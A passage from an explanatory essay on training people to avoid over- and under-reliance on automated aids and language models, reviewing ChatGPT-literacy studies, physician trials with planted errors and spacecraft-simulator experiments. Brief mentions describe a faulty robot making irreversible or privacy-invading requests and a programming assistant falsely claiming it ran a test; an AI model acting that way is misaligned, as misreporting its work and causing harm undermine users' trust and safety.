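The drop in over-reliance could be due to chance, but the rise in under-reliance was statistically significant. The full text seems to have made pupils warier of ChatGPT in general without helping them tell right solutions from wrong ones. If anything, they were worse at this than the other group, though 36 people are too few to establish that. They reported knowing more than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limits.

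These pupils rejected a wrong solution 69 times, but then solved the puzzle correctly only 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four remaining answers would have been right 25% of the time.

Telling people to be sceptical had a similar result in a study by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, which the German research centre TRR 318 summarises. Participants classified images of geometric shapes with advice from an AI that got worse during the experiment. Urging them to distrust it did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

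Practice may help users more than reading does. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave a two-hour workshop to French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils first learned how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Then they worked in small groups on tasks unrelated to the later test. For each task, they read a suggested prompt, predicted whether it would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked again.

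Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of these poor prompts, compared with 67% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop pupils' judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also matched the quality of the prompts more closely.

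The last result comes closest to showing better calibration. The choice of prompts is weaker evidence, because workshop pupils also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74% against 79%), and the groups did not differ significantly on a measure of how well they told good prompts from poor ones. Workshop pupils' final scores were only about one point higher out of 20 (11.4 against 10.3).

The timetable also determined which whole classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Twenty-seven pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker than average, their absence would have raised the workshop group's scores.

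Still, the contrast with the Estonian experiment suggests that a useful course teaches pupils what to do about a poor answer. The French pupils had practised asking again with more information, while the Estonian pupils saw a fixed solution and could only accept it or solve the puzzle alone. Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' own ratings of their knowledge of AI and their habits of thought predicted neither how they used the chatbot nor how well they scored, so a school can't judge such a course by asking pupils what they learned.

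A longer course for professionals did not fully protect them from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference material. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

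Physicians who were offered only sound recommendations from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who were offered some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, they were right on about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The others can't have been misled by it, so the effect on those who did consult it was probably larger than the difference between the group averages.

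The trial had no untrained group, because its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, required every physician to complete the training before taking part. The result shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but not whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have been right on only 40% of the flawed cases, or on the same 62%.

The study also had no physicians work without ChatGPT, which makes the harm from wrong advice hard to measure. It compared sound recommendations with flawed ones, so the gap in accuracy includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. If physicians with no recommendations would have been right 75% of the time, for example, sound advice would have raised their accuracy by about 15 points and flawed advice would have lowered it by about 13, and only the 13-point drop would reflect physicians being misled.

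To find out whether such a course protects physicians, researchers would have to randomly assign some of them to it and give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. They would also have to count how often each group rejected the right advice, since 20 hours on the failings of language models could have the same effect as four minutes did on the Estonian pupils. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that AI-literacy training may also help physicians gain more from a language model.

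AI literacy may also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. The study did not randomly assign people's knowledge of AI, so something else about the more knowledgeable users could explain the difference. But if courses do make people more confident in the work they produce with an AI, those people may check it less, even if they can recite the AI's limits.

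## Practising with simulated failures and risky events

People can learn from a course that an aid sometimes fails, but in a simulator they can experience a failure while relying on the aid and practise recovering from it without harming anyone. Muir recommended such practice in 1987, among other remedies.

Pilots have long trained in simulators for both routine flights and emergencies. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments with a simulated spacecraft to test whether similar practice changes how people use a decision aid. People who had experienced a failure checked the aid more carefully and made fewer mistakes when the same kind of failure happened again. The benefit did not clearly extend to other kinds of failure.

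### How a session works

The simulator, AutoCAMS, represents a spacecraft's life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other cabin conditions within set limits until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. The decision aid then sounds an alarm, names the fault and lists the repair steps. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but each reading stays hidden until she clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds. The researchers could therefore record what each person had looked at before accepting the aid's advice.

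In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained participants in stages. Participants first practised finding and repairing faults by hand in a four-hour session. Someone who can't recognise a leaking valve from the readings can't tell when the aid has misdiagnosed one. On another day, they practised with the aid for three 20-minute periods, during which ten faults occurred. For half the participants, the aid missed two of the ten. These participants wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each period the experimenter told them how well they had done.

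Feedback matters most for failures that are easy to overlook. If a trainee misses a silent failure and never hears about it, she will think the aid worked perfectly.

A full course would repeat this with each kind of failure, because different failures call for different checks:

| Failure | Likely mistake | How the user can catch or handle it |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm during a fault | Omission error | Look at the readings even when there is no alarm |
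| Wrong diagnosis | Commission error | Compare the readings with the diagnosis before ordering a repair |
| Alarm with no fault | Commission error (an unnecessary repair) | Compare the readings with the diagnosis before ordering a repair |
| Aid stops working | Slow or clumsy manual control | Practise the job by hand |

Users need the most practice with the situation in the last row. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong with the process. They then need to take unusual actions, so they should be more skilled than average.

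*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment that suggests which skills are most at risk. Of 56 engineering students, 14 worked manually throughout. The rest used one of three aids for two hours and then went back to manual work. The first aid only diagnosed faults, the second also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions once the person confirmed them.

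Students who had carried out the actions themselves were better at keeping oxygen within its limits than before they used the aid, while those whose aid had acted for them had become slightly worse. All three groups could still diagnose faults. Users therefore seem to need manual practice most in the tasks an aid does for them.

### Why experience may teach more than a warning

The researchers had warned every student who had an aid that it was imperfect and told them to check its diagnoses. Even so, 18 of these 42 students accepted its first wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 people working by hand, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

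A general warning doesn't show people what a failure looks like or let them practise dealing with one. Their daily experience with the aid can also weaken the warning's effect. Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops through which experience changes trust. In the first, each correct diagnosis raises the user's trust, so she checks less. Because this saves effort and nothing bad happens, she is encouraged to check even less. In the second, a failure lowers her trust and makes her check more. The researchers expected a failure to have a much stronger effect than a success.

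Participants who have experienced one planted failure may be more careful for the rest of the experiment because they suspect another, even if they have learned nothing general about using the aid. Workers back at their jobs after training may not expect planted failures there. The Berlin experiments can't separate suspicion from general learning, because they tested people in the same simulator they had trained in. A stronger test would follow people back to work and compare how they used the real aid.

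### Missed faults and wrong diagnoses

In the Berlin group's first experiment on this kind of training, some of the 24 participants experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that the aid might fail. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But an exploratory analysis described by Bahner and colleagues found that they did not look at the readings more often when the aid was silent, so the training had done little to prepare them for a fault that the aid missed.

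Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite case, with the missed faults described above. They analysed data from 23 engineering students, all of whom had heard that the aid could fail. After training, the students worked with the aid for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Experienced missed faults in training | Only warned |
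|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while there was no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

The percentages are based on very few people. For the first missed fault, they are 2 out of 11 and 8 out of 10, though a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

By the second missed fault, the people who had only been warned had also experienced a failure, during the test. That one failure seems to have been enough for them to catch up with the trained group.

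Practice with missed faults did not make people check diagnoses more. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all participants accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups.

The 74% figure shows that most people still accepted a wrong diagnosis soon after the aid had missed two faults. It is poor evidence about the training, because everyone had experienced those two misses by then. The comparison over the first nine faults is fairer, although an experiment with 23 people could easily fail to detect a modest benefit.

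Bahner and colleagues treat this as a sign of good functional specificity. The trained group had seen the aid miss faults but never misdiagnose one, so they had good reason to distrust only its alarm. But the trainers had shown them only one of the aid's weaknesses.

These experiments measured checking and errors more directly than calibration. The researchers worked out which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis, but not how often confirming it was worth the effort. The results therefore don't show whether, by Moray's standard for complacency, people ended up checking too little, too much or about the right amount.

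### The effect of one early failure

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested whether a single wrong diagnosis would protect people from accepting another. The 88 engineering students used the aid that carried out repairs, and for half of them its first diagnosis of the session was wrong. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one.

Nine of the 44 students with no earlier failure (20%) accepted this diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already seen one (5%). The researchers found this difference statistically significant. In an exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is just under 5%. The result is therefore promising but needs repeating. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes the same experiment, so it is not a second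 confirmation.

Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, the early failure sharply reduced trust, which then recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses. But their checking stayed high throughout. On average, they opened 97% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had seen no early failure. Trust ratings alone would therefore have understated the failure's lasting effect on checking.

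The extra checking did not detectably increase the time people took to accept or reject a diagnosis. The early failure seems to have reduced over-reliance, but the researchers did not report how often people in this experiment rejected correct diagnoses, so it could also have increased under-reliance.

Opening a reading didn't guarantee that people took it in. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. When the researchers stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked the students what they had seen, four of these five could not recall it correctly. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, although it had been much lower than normal.

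A trainer who only counted clicks would have concluded that all five had checked properly. Before trainees accept or reject the diagnosis, it might help to have them say what each reading shows and whether it fits.

### Do the lessons carry over?

In a 2016 experiment with a longer gap between training and testing, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system. Some used an aid that always worked, some used one that misdiagnosed faults, and others used one that missed them. A week later, they all took a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure.

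People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to be misled by a wrong diagnosis. As in the Berlin experiments, practice with one kind of failure did not prepare them for the other. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test.

Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. Another process-control experiment had a similar result with an aid that worked perfectly until it either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell much further when the diagnosis was wrong. When the aid disappeared, people took longer but made only somewhat more mistakes. An operator whose aid has disappeared knows that she has to work out the answer herself, but she has less reason to do so when the aid has already given her one.

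If trainers have time for only one kind of failure, wrong advice may therefore be the better choice. But missed faults could be the better choice if the aid often misses faults and rarely misdiagnoses them. Trainers need to know how often each failure happens and how much harm it does.

The Berlin group found narrow transfer in what people checked, which does not necessarily conflict with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust of one function can spread to another function of the same component. Someone may feel uneasy about a whole aid after a missed alarm and still check its diagnoses as before.

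Distrusting an aid doesn't always stop people from obeying it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with a visibly faulty home robot. Participants rated the robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but they still complied with its requests, including some that had irreversible effects or invaded someone's privacy. So watching an aid fail may not be enough. Trainees also need practice in refusing its advice and choosing what to do instead.

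### Can training prevent automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for information, which leads to omission and commission errors. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that both problems affect experts as well as beginners.

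In one study, wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at interpreting mammograms. In another, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

The conclusion about training seems to conflict with the Berlin experiments, which Manzey also worked on. The conflict is smaller if "prevent" means "eliminate". An early failure reduced the share of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis from about 20% to 5%, a useful improvement that did not eliminate the mistake. Practice with missed faults left most people vulnerable to wrong diagnoses.

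"Simple practice" also differs from practice with failures, because extra hours with an aid that always works give people more evidence that they can skip their checks. Manzey and colleagues cite the 2010 review when they suggest that training should take account of the value of experiencing failures.

The review's conclusion is therefore a good reason not to rely on training alone when accepting one error from the aid could kill someone, but managers would be too pessimistic if they took it to mean that training is useless.

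### The risk of teaching a false failure rate

If an aid fails five times in 50 practice trials, trainees see a failure rate of 10%. If the real rate is one in 500, or 0.2%, they have seen failures 50 times as often as they will at work. They may then check too much or stop using an aid that would have helped them.

Whether the extra checking is wasteful depends on how much harm a missed failure does. Suppose a check takes one minute and always catches the failure. At the practice failure rate of 10%, checking every output is worthwhile if a missed failure would waste more than 10 minutes. At the real rate of 0.2%, the threshold is 500 minutes.

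If a failure wastes two hours, a user who believes the practice rate will check every output, and over 500 uses she will spend 500 minutes checking to save 120. If a failure wastes 20 hours, checking every output is worthwhile at both the practice rate and the real rate, so believing the practice rate does not lead her to check too much.

An unrealistically high failure rate in practice can also make warning signs look more informative than they are. If an odd reading appears with all five failures in a practice session and with 5 of the 45 correct outputs, half the odd readings signal a failure. At work, with one failure in 500 uses, the same sign would appear with that failure and with about 55 correct outputs, so only about one odd reading in 56 would signal a failure.

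The Berlin experiments were not designed to reveal this problem, because failures were common in both training and the test. In the experiment with missed faults, the aid missed two of ten faults in training and two of 14 in the test, so participants who had learned to expect frequent failures were right to expect them in the test.

It may not be enough to tell trainees the real failure rate and explain that the session contains extra failures. In the speed-dating experiments described earlier, people gave much less weight to a stated accuracy figure once they had seen a model's score on 20 cases. A vivid practice session could similarly lead trainees to give less weight to the stated failure rate.

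A better method is available if failures cluster in a condition that users can recognise. Trainers can include many more cases from that condition while keeping the failure rate within it realistic. The table does this for the aid described earlier, whose failures all occur in a condition that comes up once in 100 uses:

| Condition | Cases in 500 uses at work | Wrong | Cases in practice | Wrong |
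|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 495 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Difficult | 5 | 1 (20%) | 25 | 5 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 1 (0.2%) | 50 | 5 (10%) |

The aid's overall failure rate during practice is still 50 times too high, but its failure rate in each condition is correct. A trainee who learns to check the aid in the difficult condition and rely on it elsewhere will have the right habits for work. If she can recognise the difficult condition, she will also learn at work how rarely it occurs.

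This doesn't work if failures occur at random. In that case, trainers can use the session to teach people how to respond to a failure, but they have to teach the real failure rate another way, because showing it accurately would take about 500 trials for each failure.

### How realistic the simulator needs to be

A simulator should include the information people will use to catch the aid's mistakes, even if it leaves out other details of the workplace. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aids were wrong, pilots often followed them even though the way the aircraft felt contradicted the advice. A simulator with only a screen couldn't teach pilots to notice that conflict, because they wouldn't feel the aircraft move.

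Practice should also include the other demands of the job. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. In AutoCAMS, participants therefore had to record a reading every minute and click on an icon when it appeared, as well as deal with faults. Someone who practises checking an aid with nothing else to do may find it easy, but then stop checking at a busy control desk.

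The planted failures need to be realistic too. If every wrong diagnosis during training is absurd, people will learn to look out only for absurd ones. Trainers could avoid this by replaying mistakes the aid has made in tests or in real use, including ones that experienced users missed.

The Berlin simulator met some of these requirements better than others. It was more complex than a typical laboratory task, and the participants were engineering students, who resemble the people who might operate such a system. But Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that participants had only a few hours to develop habits that take months or years to form at work.

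### Driving simulators

Driving suits this kind of training because nobody can safely stage a missed collision warning on a public road. Koustanai, Mas and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarization with a Forward Collision Warning on driving simulator*, and Koustanaï, Cavallo and colleagues (2012), in *Simulator Training With a Forward Collision Warning System*, studied simulator practice with a system that warns drivers of a possible collision ahead. They looked at how drivers interacted with the system and how much they trusted it.

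In another simulator experiment, 42 people experienced dangerous lane changes in four stages over a month. They first drove without help, then with a collision-avoidance system that adapted to the situation. Collisions fell significantly as soon as they had the system. Their trust, understanding and driving improved in the last two stages, which gave them training and more experience with the system.

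Everyone went through the stages in turn, so some of the later improvement could have come from ordinary practice with the system or simulator. The rise in trust also doesn't show that participants' trust better matched the system's reliability. To isolate the benefit of experiencing failures, researchers would need to give two groups the same amount of driving but expose only one to failures. They could then test both groups with correct warnings, false alarms and missed hazards.

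### Exploring the limits of robots and language models

In active exploration, users try to make the aid fail instead of waiting for the trainer to plant a failure. The harbour user might choose pictures she expects to confuse the aid, predict its label for each one, and compare her prediction with the result. A wrong prediction reveals a mistake in her mental model, whether the aid did better or worse than she expected.

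Bainbridge describes a similar way of learning in industrial plants. Operators who learn to control a plant without formal training come up with strategies to try based on how they think it might behave. Exploration lets users test such beliefs while mistakes do little harm.

Users who explore the aid on their own may concentrate on failures that are easy or amusing to produce. Because they are looking for failures, they will also see far more of them than they would at work. A trainer could let them explore first, then show them important cases they missed and tell them the aid's success rate on ordinary cases.

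Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, propose a more structured version for military systems that can make their own decisions. Operators and testers would work with a system in many scenarios of varying difficulty, both to help them calibrate their trust and to test whether the system follows the principles its designers programmed into it. The two are combined because nobody can test every situation the system might face. But a system that behaves well in practice scenarios could still fail in others, so a successful session could give operators too much confidence.

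Pagliarani and colleagues make a similar proposal, "capability onboarding", for robots in homes and workplaces. People would experience a robot's limits in structured first sessions before using it unsupervised. They contrast this with partially automated cars, whose drivers often find out what the car can't do when it fails during their first few drives.

Pagliarani and colleagues propose capability onboarding but don't report a trial of it. Based on their argument, researchers could measure its success by asking people to estimate how often a robot will succeed at each task, comparing the estimates with the robot's record, and observing when people intervene. They would have to test several tasks, because someone who sees a robot grasp objects reliably may wrongly assume that it will also hand them over safely. The sessions should include successes as well as failures, since some users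 will trust the robot too little.

Practice is harder to design for language models because they can make so many kinds of mistakes. In the trial of physicians in Pakistan described earlier, researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, but only to test people who had already completed a course. Trainers could use similar cases for practice by showing physicians what they missed and then giving them new cases. For a programming assistant, a session might include code that fails on unusual inputs, code that solves the wrong problem, and a false claim that the assistant has run a test.

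The Berlin results suggest that practice with one of these mistakes may not help with the others. A trial would therefore need to test people on kinds of error that they had not seen in training. It would also need to include plenty of correct output, to measure under-reliance.

### How long the benefit lasts and what it costs

The benefit of one early failure in the Berlin experiment lasted at least two hours. Two of the 22 people who had seen 20 correct diagnoses since the first wrong one accepted a second wrong diagnosis, compared with none of the 22 who had seen only five. The protection may have been fading, but two people are far too few to tell.

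Longer gaps could easily weaken the lesson. Over six weeks, drivers in the adaptive cruise control study described earlier tended to forget problems they had read about but never encountered. People may remember a failure better if they experience it than if they read about it, but the memory could still fade after months without another failure.

How often people need refresher sessions depends partly on how much they use the aid. If it fails once in 500 uses, someone who uses it 50 times a day will meet a failure every ten working days on average, while someone who uses it five times a day will meet one about every 100 working days. The second person gets much less practice with failures at work, so she needs the simulator more.

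Trainers also have to update sessions when the aid changes. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a robot's software may improve while its user still believes what she learned during onboarding. Its hardware may also wear out while months of uneventful use make her more confident. A refresher that replays old failures could leave both mistakes uncorrected.

This kind of practice may not take long for people who already know their job. In the experiment with missed faults, practice with the aid took one hour, while learning to diagnose faults by hand took a four-hour session. An employer would also have to pay for a simulator and for someone to design the failures, check that they are realistic and give feedback.

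A rough calculation shows when this might be worthwhile. A worker who receives 10,000 diagnoses a year from an aid that is wrong once in 500 will see about 20 wrong ones. If training reduces her chance of accepting each one from 20% to 5%, as in the Berlin experiment, it will prevent about three mistakes a year. An eight-hour session would save more time than it takes within a year if each prevented mistake saved more than about two hours and 40 minutes.

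This assumes that the benefit lasts all year, which none of these experiments tested, and it leaves out any extra time she spends checking. If the aid were wrong only once in 5,000 times, annual sessions would prevent one mistake about every three years, so they would be worthwhile only if preventing each mistake saved more than about 27 hours.
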